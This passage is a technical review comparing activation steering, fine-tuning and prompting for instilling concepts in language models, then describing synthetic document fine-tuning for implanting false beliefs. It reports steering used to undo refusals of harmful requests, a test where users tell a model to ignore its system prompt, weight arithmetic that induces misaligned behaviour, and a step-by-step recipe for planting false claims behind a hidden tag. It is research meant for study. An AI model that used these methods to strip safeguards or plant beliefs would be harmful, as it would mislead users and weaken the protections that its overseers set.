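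That conclusion is a little too strong, because formulas with different terms can still give the same result. Suppose an MLP takes a single number x and computes W_d x², and fine-tuning raises W_d from 1 to 1.01. The output rises by 0.01x². Adding Δx to the original model's input raises the output by 2xΔx to first order, which is the same if Δx = 0.005x. Steering before the MLP can therefore reproduce this update, but Δx must be 0.005 when x is 1 and 0.015 when x is 3, so a constant vector would not work for both. With thousands of dimensions, the necessary Δx might not exist, or might be so large that the first-order formula no longer applies.

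Adila and colleagues steer later, after the whole block, once the model has added the MLP's output to the residual stream. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output made up only 40–70% of the magnitude of the block's output, depending on the layer. An adapter (a small trained component) placed after the block can read all of the block's output, including the part from attention and earlier layers that an adapter reading only the MLP's output would miss.

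This choice makes no difference for an ordinary steering vector, since adding v to the MLP's output before that output joins the stream gives the same sum as adding v afterwards. It matters only when the added vector depends on what the adapter reads. Reading the whole stream can also be a disadvantage, because the adapter receives the MLP's output already mixed with everything else, and a linear adapter can separate them perfectly only in special cases.

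### What each method cannot express

Adila and colleagues consider a simplified layer that computes x + W₂F(x), where F(x) stands for the MLP's internal features. Their Proposition 4.1 holds F fixed and allows two kinds of change. Fine-tuning can alter only W₂, so it leaves the x term unchanged. Steering can only multiply the whole sum by a matrix, so it applies the same matrix to both terms. Together, the two methods can produce almost any combination of x and F(x), which neither can do alone.

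As a one-dimensional example, suppose F is ReLU, W₂ is 1, and we want the layer to output the absolute value of x, so that inputs of 2 and −2 both give 2. In the table, p is the new value of W₂ and q is the steering multiplier.

| Layer | Formula | Output for 2 | Output for −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x + ReLU(x) | 4 | −2 |
| Fine-tuning | x + p ReLU(x) | 2 + 2p | −2 |
| Steering | q(x + ReLU(x)) | 4q | −2q |
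| Both | q(x + p ReLU(x)) | q(2 + 2p) | −2q |

Fine-tuning W₂ cannot change the output for −2, because ReLU is zero there. Steering would need q = 0.5 for the first input and q = −1 for the second. With both methods, q = −1 and p = −2 give the right answer each time. (The general proof appears to contain a slip, inverting a matrix A − I where it should invert A, but the conclusion survives.)

However, real fine-tuning can also change F. If it flips the sign of the weight inside ReLU and sets W₂ to 2, the layer computes x + 2ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, without any steering. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that tuning inside F might help, but say that a limit remains if F cannot represent the identity function. Two ReLU units are enough to represent it, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The proposition is correct for a layer with fixed features and may be a fair guide to small updates, but it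 does not show that full fine-tuning of a large model has the same limit.

### Accuracy on ordinary tasks

To test these ideas, Adila and colleagues placed an adapter after every block:

x ← x + W₂φ(W₁x)

W₁ reduces the activation vector x to eight numbers, and W₂ turns them into an addition to the stream. In the main comparison, φ is the identity, so the addition is a low-rank matrix times x. Training W₁ and W₂ uses the same loss as fine-tuning. This is steering in the sense that the original weights stay frozen and the adapter edits activations, but it is closer to LoRA than to a steering vector built by subtraction.

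They trained four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on six tasks that included yes-or-no questions, school mathematics and working out long nested lists. Each model's average accuracy across the tasks came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, while training at most about 0.04% as many parameters. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment on mathematics problems, the adapters scored up to 84.7%, compared with 81.5% for LoRA.

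These are good results, although the comparison with LoRA is less one-sided than the paper's summary suggests. On Qwen 3 4B, LoRA averaged 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the adapter 0.9 points below it. Some of the near-ties are also weak evidence about either method. Winogrande has two options per question, so guessing would score about 50%, and Gemma 3 1B scored 51.4% after full fine-tuning and 50.8% with the adapter.

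In a smaller comparison, Adila and colleagues also trained a single constant vector for each layer, which is more relevant to ordinary steering because the addition is the same for every input. On average, this version scored 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. The gap varied widely between tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the constant vectors matched full fine-tuning on Winogrande, with 86.6% against 86.4%. On Qwen 3 4B, they scored 65.3% on nested lists, against 77.1% for full fine-tuning. It seems plausible that a task with many intermediate steps gains more from a change that depends on the input, though one task is not enough to be sure.

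Adila and colleagues also report that training weights and activations together can beat either method alone by up to 3.8%. They forced the outputs of the two parts to be orthogonal (at right angles), because the parts tended to learn the same directions when trained together without restriction. The 3.8% figure appears to come from yes-or-no questions on Llama 3.2 1B, where joint training reached 88.5% and LoRA of rank 8 reached 84.7%. But LoRA of rank 16, which has slightly more trained parameters than the joint method, reached nearly the same score, 88.4%, and it beat joint training on Winogrande, 64.3% to 59.3%.

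All of these tasks measure skill. They don't test whether a model has taken up a fact or a value, or whether the change affects unrelated replies, so high accuracy on them is only indirect evidence about how well a method instils a concept.

### Steering as a change in log-odds

For concepts, a more useful theory relates the steering strength to how often the concept shows up. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering adds a constant to the concept's log-odds. If p is the probability that a reply fits the concept, its log-odds are

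log(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. The proposal assumes the model represents the concept along a single direction that a linear probe can read. It also assumes the log-odds rise in proportion to the activation along that direction. Adding αv then raises the log-odds by kα, where k depends on the vector.

Suppose a model gives a reply that fits some persona 1% of the time. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds raises that probability to about 4%, and adding 5 raises it to about 60%. If the probability started at 50%, adding 1.5 would raise it to 82%. Moderate steering can therefore have little visible effect on an unlikely behaviour, while stronger steering can make it the usual response.

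Bigelow and colleagues describe this in Bayesian terms, with steering altering the prior odds of a concept and examples in the prompt supplying evidence for it. With N examples in the prompt, their formula is

log-odds = kα + b + γN^q

where b sets the starting point, γ sets how much the examples count, and q is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before. To take invented numbers, let b = −4.6, γ = 1 and q = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs about 21 examples before the persona becomes more likely than not. If steering adds 1.5, it needs about 10.

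The researchers tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and a belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1000 statements. The prompt gave up to 128 examples of answers in character, then asked the model whether it would say a given statement, yes or no. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. This test is fairly demanding because the formula requires steering to add the same amount however many examples the prompt contains, which could easily have been false.

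The fit covers a limited range, from −3 to 3 for some personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for others. It describes choices between two answers, averaged over many questions. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, one of the other models.

If the formula does hold for topics, a constant vector can leak little into unrelated text at one strength and a great deal at another, even though its direction is the same. Suppose a model mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in 10% of replies about San Francisco and 0.01% of letters about tax. Adding 5 to the log-odds of both raises these rates to 94% and 1.5%, which is nearly ideal. Adding 10 raises them to almost 100% and 69%.

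Bigelow and colleagues compared steering with prompting. Xu and colleagues compared it with training by multiplying trained weight changes by a variable strength, as one would scale a steering vector. They measured log-odds by comparing the model's loss on two replies to the same prompt, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. For weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors alike, the log-odds rose in a roughly straight line at low strengths, then bent and levelled off. The probability that the model would produce a usable reply of either kind was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength moved away from zero in either direction.

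The similar shapes suggest that the methods may work in the same way, but the straight part is weak evidence for this because nearly any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. Xu and colleagues also fitted a formula to the whole curve, and it usually explained over 95% of the variation. This close fit is less impressive because the formula has nine adjustable numbers, including separate ones for positive and negative strengths.

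Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived similar curves for a simplified model in which every concept is a separate group of tokens and the model has learned its training data perfectly. The target concept's probability follows an S-shaped curve as α increases, but most individual tokens become more likely, peak and then decline as probability concentrates on a few tokens. When the team steered real models towards joy with an α of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter".

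Their theory also shows that a small amount of steering raises the model's average loss on its training text in proportion to α², so doubling a small α makes the increase about four times as large. This result does not favour training over steering, because the proof assumes a model whose loss is already as low as it can go, and a small change to such a model's weights could not lower the loss either.

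At the other extreme, a large enough α makes the output independent of the prompt. Transformers rescale the residual stream before converting it into scores for tokens. When αv is far larger than everything else in the stream, the rescaled stream depends only on the direction of αv, so every prompt leads to the same scores.

Even at moderate strengths, steering may put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, steered activations almost surely differ from those that any prompt would give. The result covers random vectors and difference-in-means vectors. The difference may be small, however. There are only countably many prompts, while activations vary continuously, so even a tiny random change would almost surely produce activations that match no prompt. The theorem does not establish how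 close the nearest prompt comes or whether the model's replies would differ.

### How far the equivalences reach

A constant vector is equal to a bias whatever its size, but the comparison with fine-tuning inside an MLP works only for small changes because it drops the squared terms. For a change of 1% in the earlier example, the dropped part is only 0.0001. For a change of 50%, 1.5² is 2.25 and the first-order estimate is 2, so the estimate misses a fifth of the increase. An adjustment to tone might be small enough for the approximation, but making a model bring every conversation round to a bridge probably isn't. Adila and colleagues warn that the link may not hold when changes are large.

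They also analyse one layer at a time, using a hypothetical "oracle" that adds the exact difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. If an adapter could reproduce this difference at every layer, the steered model would match the fine-tuned one. In practice, each layer's match is approximate, and each layer receives the errors of those before it. An error that grew by 5% per layer would be nearly five times as large after 32 layers. The trained adapters can compensate for one another, which may be why they do well, but a standard steering vector acts at a single layer, so no later adapter can correct its errors.

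The difference between being able to express a function and learning it from data is more important. The oracle exists for any fine-tuned model, but computing it requires fine-tuning the model first. *AxBench* provides a clearer example because it applies vectors from ReFT-r1 and plain gradient descent in the same way, as multiples of a fixed direction. ReFT-r1 still scored far higher, so the gap must come from how each method finds its vector and sets the steering strength.

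Robertson and colleagues similarly argue that a good vector often exists for a concept that seems impossible to steer, and that the difficulty lies in finding the right layer and strength. The range of settings that work is wide for some concepts and narrow for others, partly because the direction for a concept can change from one question to another, which makes the average direction a poor compromise. Concepts whose direction varied more took longer to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and reached lower best scores (−0.46). Both correlations are moderate, and the second suggests that a better search would not work for every concept.

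A search can also find only what the model can compute. As Bigelow and colleagues note, if a model does not represent a concept, no amount of steering will change its belief in that concept. A difference-in-means vector from texts about the invented Python 4 could probably make a model write more about programming, and perhaps use odd punctuation. It is much less likely to convey both the double semicolon and the rules for a third truth value, because averaging blends everything the texts have in common into one direction. A change to the weight matrices can affect the model's answers to a question about punctuation and a question about logic in different ways, provided that training on the documents finds such a change.

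## Benchmarks that run training and steering on the same concepts

A steering vector can match some changes to the weights, but that doesn't show which method works better for someone with a real concept and a few dozen examples. To find out, Wu and colleagues ran twelve methods on the same concepts in *AxBench* and scored all the replies the same way. Later studies have changed the ranking, mainly by finding better ways to train a steering vector.

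### The AxBench results

The twelve methods were prompting, three kinds of fine-tuning and eight kinds of steering. Wu and colleagues tested them on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. For each of two layers in each model, they drew 500 concepts from a public list of labels for SAE features. The list includes subjects a reply can mention and properties of text, such as syntax errors in code.

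Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o mini wrote 72 replies that included the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary replies to other instructions. Fine-tuning used only the replies with the concept. Prompting placed an instruction about the concept before the user's request.

The paper classes LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it is a hybrid of training and steering. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a low-rank edit to the activations, so the edit depends on the input.

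| Method | Score, 2B | Score, 9B | Average score | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

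The steering scores are out of 2 and combine the marks for concept, relevance and fluency. No reply can score between 0 and 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at most 24% of the replies steered by difference in means scored above 0 on all three. For prompting, the share is between 45% and 89%.

The average column makes full fine-tuning look worse than it should. Wu and colleagues ran it only on the 2B model and the first 20 concepts because it is resource-intensive, so its score of 0.676 should be compared with prompting's 0.71 on that model. Prompting's lead comes almost entirely from the 9B model, which is presumably better at following instructions. LoRA did slightly worse on the 9B model than on the 2B.

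Counting wins narrows the gap between training and the best steering method. ReFT-r1 beat the SAE feature on 81.8% of concepts, with ties counting as half a win, and LoRA did so on 82.5%. Prompting managed 94.5%. (The paper's text gives ReFT-r1 a win rate of 88.0%, but the lower figure is the one in its table.)

Seventy-two replies is also very little data compared with the billions of tokens used to post-train a model such as Olmo 3. The results are therefore a guide to fine-tuning on small datasets, and a developer with thousands of varied examples might get a different ranking. The replies stopped at 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, so a model that would have become incoherent after that point was not marked down for it. A single judge, GPT-4o mini, scored everything.

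Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the list of concepts leans towards individual words and misses more abstract ideas. Every concept on it is something a reply can mention or display, so the ranking applies to topics and styles and may not hold for facts or values.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

The detection column gives the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The linear probe is almost the best detector in the table, but it has the worst steering score.

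Suppose, for example, that a concept adds 1 to the first entry of an activation vector, while some unrelated property of the text adds a varying amount n to both entries. Texts with the concept then have activations (1 + n, n), and texts without it have (n, n). The ideal detector is (1, −1), because the subtraction cancels n and leaves 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for texts without it. But steering with (1, −1) also pushes the second entry down, which the concept never does. The difference in means, averaged over enough texts, is (1, 0). This is a worse detector, because n remains in the reading, but it is exactly the change that the concept makes.

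In a probe with thousands of entries, much of the vector's length may come from components that cancel unrelated signals. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make a similar point about SAEs. They expect the vector an SAE uses for reading activations to contain more than the concept, and they prefer the vector it uses for writing.

A detector can also rely on something that accompanies the concept. In the *AxBench* training data, it could use any difference between GPT-4o mini's prose and Gemma's. Even a classifier that used only word counts scored 0.914 on detection. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

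Conversely, training can evidently find a direction that produces a behaviour without finding the one that best detects it. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) tested directions learned by LoRA and a relative of LoReFT as detectors. Averaged over the layers of each model, they were 68–74% accurate, only a little better than random directions at 66–68%. Directions from a good probe reached 93–97%. This gap is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the same vector for steering and monitoring.

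### A better way to train the vector

The lowest score in *AxBench*, 0.026, went to a vector trained by plain gradient descent on the replies with the concept. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this low score was mostly due to how the vector was trained rather than to the simplicity of a single vector.

Their method, reference-free preference steering or RePS, uses pairs of replies to the same request, one with the concept (y_c) and one without it (y). With αv added to the activations, the model should prefer y_c. The measure of preference is

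Δ⁺ = (β/|y_c|) log p(y_c) − (1/|y|) log p(y)

Dividing by |y_c| and |y|, the lengths of the replies, stops length from deciding the result. The weight β is at least 1 and rises when the original model considers y_c much less likely than y. A second measure, Δ⁻, swaps the roles of the two replies. For this one, the software removes the part of the activations that points along v, and the model should prefer y. The loss is

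−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The vector therefore has to make the concept likely when it is present and unlikely when it is absent.

BiPO, an earlier preference method, compares the steered model with the original and favours staying close to it. This works poorly for unusual behaviour, since the original model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. RePS drops this constraint. Wu, Yu and colleagues also drew a random steering strength at each training step, so the vector had to work over a range of strengths, and they searched for good settings separately for each method.

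The table gives the results for the ordinary loss and for RePS. The 2B and 9B figures are averages over the four sets of concepts from *AxBench*.

| What training adjusts | Ordinary loss, 2B and 9B | RePS, 2B and 9B | RePS, 12B | RePS, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

With the ordinary loss, the vector's score rose from 0.026 to 0.65, which must be due to changes in the training procedure, such as random strengths and the search for settings. The new loss, RePS, added another 0.07. LoRA and LoReFT scored about the same with the ordinary loss as they had in *AxBench*, which suggests that the two papers' results for the 2B and 9B models are comparable. On those models, a well-trained vector did about as well as LoRA. BiPO's vector averaged only 0.19.

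The layer still made a large difference. On the 9B model, the RePS vector scored 0.892 at layer 20 and 0.624 at layer 31. Prompting remained ahead with an overall score of 0.89, although the vector beat it at layer 10 of the 2B model, 0.756 to 0.698.

The 12B and 27B figures come from newer Gemma 3 models, 100 concepts and replies of up to 768 tokens, so they aren't comparable with the first two columns. In the larger models, prompting scored 1.49 and 1.55, and the single vector clearly outperformed LoRA. That result may be weak evidence of LoRA's limits, because LoReFT's sharp drop to 0.44 looks like a tuning failure, and Wu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search might raise the scores of both LoRA and LoReFT.

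They also found a case where steering works better than prompting. They chose 20 rules of the kind found in system prompts and tried to stop a model from producing the corresponding behaviour while a user told it to ignore its system prompt. On the 27B model, a system prompt scored 0.275 out of 2 and the RePS vector scored 0.734. The software adds the vector, so a user's message cannot remove it. Prompts did worse as the models got larger, because larger models are better at following instructions, including the user's instruction to ignore the system prompt.

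Without an attack, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering did, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 on the 27B model, although that test used a different set of concepts. A user can't delete a fine-tuned model's weights either, so a model trained not to show the behaviour would be an obvious comparison, but these suppression tests did not include one.

### Sparse autoencoders with better labels

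SAEs did badly in *AxBench* partly because of their labels. An automatic pipeline had written each feature's label from the texts that activated it, and a wrong or shallow label would lead to a low score even if the feature steered well.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead used labels from people, the topic tags that users add to posts on Stack Exchange. They took posts from 11 forums, on subjects such as cooking, physics and sport. They measured how often each feature was active in each post and looked for the tag that best matched this pattern. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, kept features whose effect on the model's output passed a threshold, and chose the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each forum. They then steered Gemma 2 9B at two layers, trying 20 strengths for every pair.

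On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is weak because Jørgensen and Hansen reused LoRA's published score and did not train it on the new tags. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on the original labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier and that LoRA might have improved by just as much.

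The comparison with prompting is more convincing because both methods used the same concepts. Steering scored well below prompting on the concept mark with the original labels, but the gap mostly closed with the new ones. Features chosen by the new procedure also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so some of the improvement came from choosing better features. Wu and colleagues chose a strength for every concept in *AxBench*, so the paper appears to be mistaken when it suggests that steering did worse there partly because all features had the same strength.

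Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't get the procedure to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it. They also doubt the method has much practical use, and describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model.

Their examples include some strange scores. When they steered a model towards ornithology and asked it for the history of Walt Disney, it described him as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up alongside finches and sparrows in Argentina. The judge gave this 0 for the concept. Such errors lower the scores of methods that express a concept in odd ways, which steering probably does more often than prompting.

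### Letting the strength depend on the text

A rank-1 weight change can respond to some inputs and ignore others, which a constant vector cannot do. Hsu and colleagues gave steering the same ability with contextual linear activation steering, or CLAS. It calculates the strength afresh for each token:

x ← x + (c · x + c₀)d

The direction d comes from a probe and stays fixed. Training adjusts only c and c₀, separately at each layer, using the ordinary loss on example replies. The term (c · x)d has the same form as the rank-1 change b(a · x), so CLAS is close to a LoRA update whose output direction is fixed before training.

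In one demonstration, the model had to return a negative rewrite of a document, then a positive rewrite, then an exact copy. CLAS could change the sentiment from one part of the output to the next, but steering at a fixed strength could not, because the sign of the strength pushes the whole output towards one sentiment.

The main experiment used 11 tasks, such as solving mathematics problems step by step, translating into Chinese or French, and using ornate vocabulary. The prompts did not tell the model to do these things. Training used 10 example replies per task. The next table shows the average success rate on 10 of the tasks. ReFT here is a version of LoReFT, and both ReFT and LoRA had rank 1.

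| Model | Fixed strength | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5% | 58.3% | 62.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 86.3% | 78.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1% | 88.4% | 77.9% | 84.9% |

CLAS did best on three of the four models, but it also had more information. To find d, it used up to 200 prompts per task, each labelled for whether it contained the concept, while LoRA and ReFT had only the ten replies. The unequal data may fairly reflect practice, because labels are much easier to collect than replies.

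CLAS's advantage over LoRA shrank with more example replies. With 100 replies and all 11 tasks, LoRA was ahead on Llama 3.1 8B (87.2% to 82.7%) and on the 1B model, while CLAS led by about one point on the other two models. With 450 replies, however, CLAS beat LoRA on all four. LoRA's scores fell on every model between 100 and 450 replies, which is hard to explain unless its training settings were poor. Each task had only 50 test prompts, so small differences mean little.

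Prompting was again a strong baseline. When Hsu and colleagues told Qwen what the task was, its success rates on the same ten tasks averaged 86.8%, about level with CLAS.

The eleventh task, getting a model to comply with harmful requests, was the exception. An explicit prompt succeeded at most 13% of the time, since the models had learned to refuse. CLAS succeeded 65–88% of the time, depending on the model, and steering with a fixed strength 39–76%. LoRA and ReFT succeeded at most 2% of the time, which was no better than the unmodified model and usually worse. The LoRA training seems to have broken the models, since they also lost 45–67 percentage points on average across all 11 tasks. These results are therefore probably not evidence that fine-tuning cannot remove refusals.

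Whether the steering strength needs to vary depends on the concept. Across the four models, CLAS averaged 76% on step-by-step mathematics, compared with 42% for a fixed strength. On ornate vocabulary, the fixed strength did slightly better, with 82% against 77%. This fits the earlier argument that a constant vector suits stylistic habits.

In a control experiment that replaced the probe's direction with a random one, CLAS still averaged 72.4% on Qwen over the 11 tasks, compared with 32.0% for a random direction at a fixed strength. This makes it harder to say what d contributes, and much of the method's success must come from the trained numbers in c. LoReFT and RePS also learn from example replies, so the steering methods that compete with fine-tuning are largely small training methods themselves.

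### Side effects as the strength rises

A high concept score is of little use if the model becomes worse at everything else. In *AxBench*, every increase in steering strength made replies less relevant to the instruction. At the earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell, so beyond some point stronger steering reduced both the concept score and relevance.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured more kinds of damage. They ran 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma 2 models and the *AxBench* concepts. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to generate new training data, with 72 pairs of replies for each concept. Besides relevance and fluency, they tested knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and willingness to answer harmful requests.

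The researchers averaged eleven of these measures and plotted the result against the concept mark at each strength. Side effects generally grew as the concept became more prominent. No steering method beat a well-written prompt's concept mark without causing more damage overall. The average weights every measure equally, so someone who cared mainly about mathematics might rank the methods differently.

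The results below are for the 2B model on 50 concepts, except for full fine-tuning, which covers only 13. The first three columns of figures show the change from the unmodified model in scores out of 2. A-PSR is a recent steering method that learns a vector for every layer and, like CLAS, varies its strength with the activations. The last column shows the share of the improvement in overall score that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

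| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| RePS vector | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

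LoRA did better than the RePS vector in every column, even though the two had similar averages in the RePS paper. The layer could explain some of this discrepancy, because Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20, where LoRA was also well ahead on the 2B model in the RePS paper. They also fixed one strength for each method, whereas the RePS paper used a separately chosen strength for each concept.

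These figures only partly support the ratings by Ostermann and colleagues, who put steering ahead of both LoRA and full fine-tuning on specificity. Full fine-tuning loses the most relevance here, but LoRA does less damage than the RePS vector while instilling more of the concept. Difference in means loses little relevance, mainly because it has little effect overall, and it loses the most fluency of any method in the table.

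Mentioning a concept in every reply inevitably makes some replies less relevant, so the losses on knowledge and mathematics are easier to interpret as damage.

The damage also depends on the behaviour being instilled. When Hsu and colleagues made Llama 3.1 70B refuse toxic requests, its average performance across their 11 tasks fell by 8 points with fixed-strength steering, 30 with CLAS, 34 with LoRA and 55 with ReFT. When they made the same model solve mathematics step by step, fixed-strength steering caused the largest drop, 14 points, and LoRA caused a drop of only 5. A general-knowledge test might have missed much of this damage, because performance tended to fall less on broad tasks than on narrow ones.

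If damage is unavoidable, the practical approach is to limit it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for difference-in-means vectors in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The seven behaviours included flattery of the user, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. For each behaviour, Raj first chose the best layer, then the strength that had the largest effect without lowering accuracy by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. This limit applied separately to each of three multiple-choice tests. It had to hold at the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval, so that a lucky result on a small sample would not pass.

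Raj fixed the layer and strength, then tested the steering settings on new questions. The effects on behaviour held up well, with a correlation of 0.945 between the first and second measurements. The limits on damage held up less well. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5% of the settings passed the second test on both behaviour and ability, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points.

The 1-point limit may be too strict for tests of this size, so some of the failures could come from harmless changes. Suppose steering changes whether a model is right on 5% of 1500 questions, with as many improvements as mistakes. The true loss is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.1 points either way, so the setting would fail.

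Raj found that some settings that passed the three tests still reduced abilities outside the protected tests, and that effects measured by a choice between two answers did not always carry over to free writing. The study included no fine-tuned model for comparison. One would be useful because training has its own ways to trade effect against damage, through early stopping and the size of a LoRA addition.

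### Behaviour and character

Two studies from 2025 compare training with steering on traits that are closer to what developers want in an assistant. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger fine-tune a model twice on small datasets, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite. They subtract one set of weight changes from the other and add a multiple of the difference to the original weights:

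W ← W + α(ΔW_towards − ΔW_away)

This applies difference in means to weights. The subtraction should remove whatever the two rounds of training have in common, such as the format of the data, and α adjusts the strength of the result. Fierro and Roger used it to reduce flattery and to induce misaligned behaviour. It often generalised further than activation steering, changing behaviour in situations unlike the training data before general ability declined. Both methods start from contrasting examples and have an adjustable strength, so this comparison is better evidence for changing weights than one between a tuned vector and a single attempt at fine-tuning.

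In *Open Character Training*, Maiya and colleagues trained three open-weight models to adopt 11 characters, including a humorous one, a caring one and a malevolent one. Some of the training data came from the models' own reflections on their character. The trained characters withstood adversarial prompts better than those produced by a system prompt or activation steering, and their replies were more coherent. Scores on common tests of ability changed little or not at all. *AxBench* doesn't measure whether a character persists under pressure, which is a large part of what people mean by character.

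The largest gap in these studies is in their coverage of facts. None of them tests a steered model for belief depth using the methods of Slocum and colleagues, and no other published study seems to either. Such a test would not be hard to run for the claim about cakes. An experimenter could subtract average activations on recipes that use 350°F from those on recipes that use 450°F, steer with the result, and then ask the model for a bakery's maintenance budget or argue with it over four turns. The vector might make the model write "450" more often, or just write about hotter ovens, and running the same tests on bread and roast chicken would help distinguish these effects.

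## Experiments that implant facts with synthetic documents

Researchers have tested belief depth much more thoroughly in trained models than in steered ones. Most of this work uses synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). SDF works well for many false claims, but later experiments have found limits that the early tests missed.

### The procedure for the cake claim

To make a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F, Slocum and colleagues would go through these steps:

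1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It might explain that professional bakers use 450°F because it gives a dark crust and a quick, even rise.
2. Have a language model list types of document that could exist in that world, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks.
3. Have it list ideas for each type, for instance a news story about a bakery's new ovens.
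4. Have it write the documents, at about 500 tokens each.
5. Have it criticise and revise each document, removing contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]".
6. Put the same short tag at the top of every document, and leave the tag out of the training loss.
7. Mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
8. Train the model on the mixture with LoRA, using the next-token loss from pretraining.

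The long description settles questions that a single sentence would leave open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. Without an agreed answer, thousands of documents could contradict one another.

The main experiments used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each claim. The synthetic documents total about 20 million tokens, or 0.0003% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Generating them with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, cost about $80 per claim, which is cheap for a training method but far more than a steering vector costs.

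### The tag and the web pages

If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by predicting cakes in any text, and this tendency is a likely cause of leakage. Including web pages in the training data discourages it, because predicting cakes raises the loss on the web pages, which make up half of the training texts.

The tag gives the model a better way to predict the topic, because text after the tag is about cakes and text without it could be about anything. Users never type the tag, so an ordinary conversation doesn't trigger the topic. The software leaves the tag out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to produce it. When Slocum and colleagues included the tag in the loss, belief in the implanted facts fell on some tests.

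Adding web pages made models mention the implanted topic less often in unrelated answers, and adding the tag reduced the mentions further. Some models trained without the web pages and the tag could also name the implanted topic when the researchers told them that their recent training had contained something false. They did this about as often when told that it had contained something true, so the topic was probably just prominent, and there was no sign that the models suspected the claim. Using the web pages and the tag together almost removed this side effect.

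The final models still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also reduced leakage but weakened the belief. Narrow training also leaves traces inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines these traces using five false claims, including one about baking cakes.

Without the tag, the model keeps the belief but mostly loses the tendency to talk about cakes. Presumably this is because the tag helps the model predict the topic, but once the topic is oven temperatures, the same weights make 450°F more likely with or without the tag.

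### SDF compared with prompting and direct editing

Slocum and colleagues implanted their 24 false claims one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been trained to act as an assistant. They sorted the claims into four classes by plausibility. The cutoff in the table is the date when the model's training data end.

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
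| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

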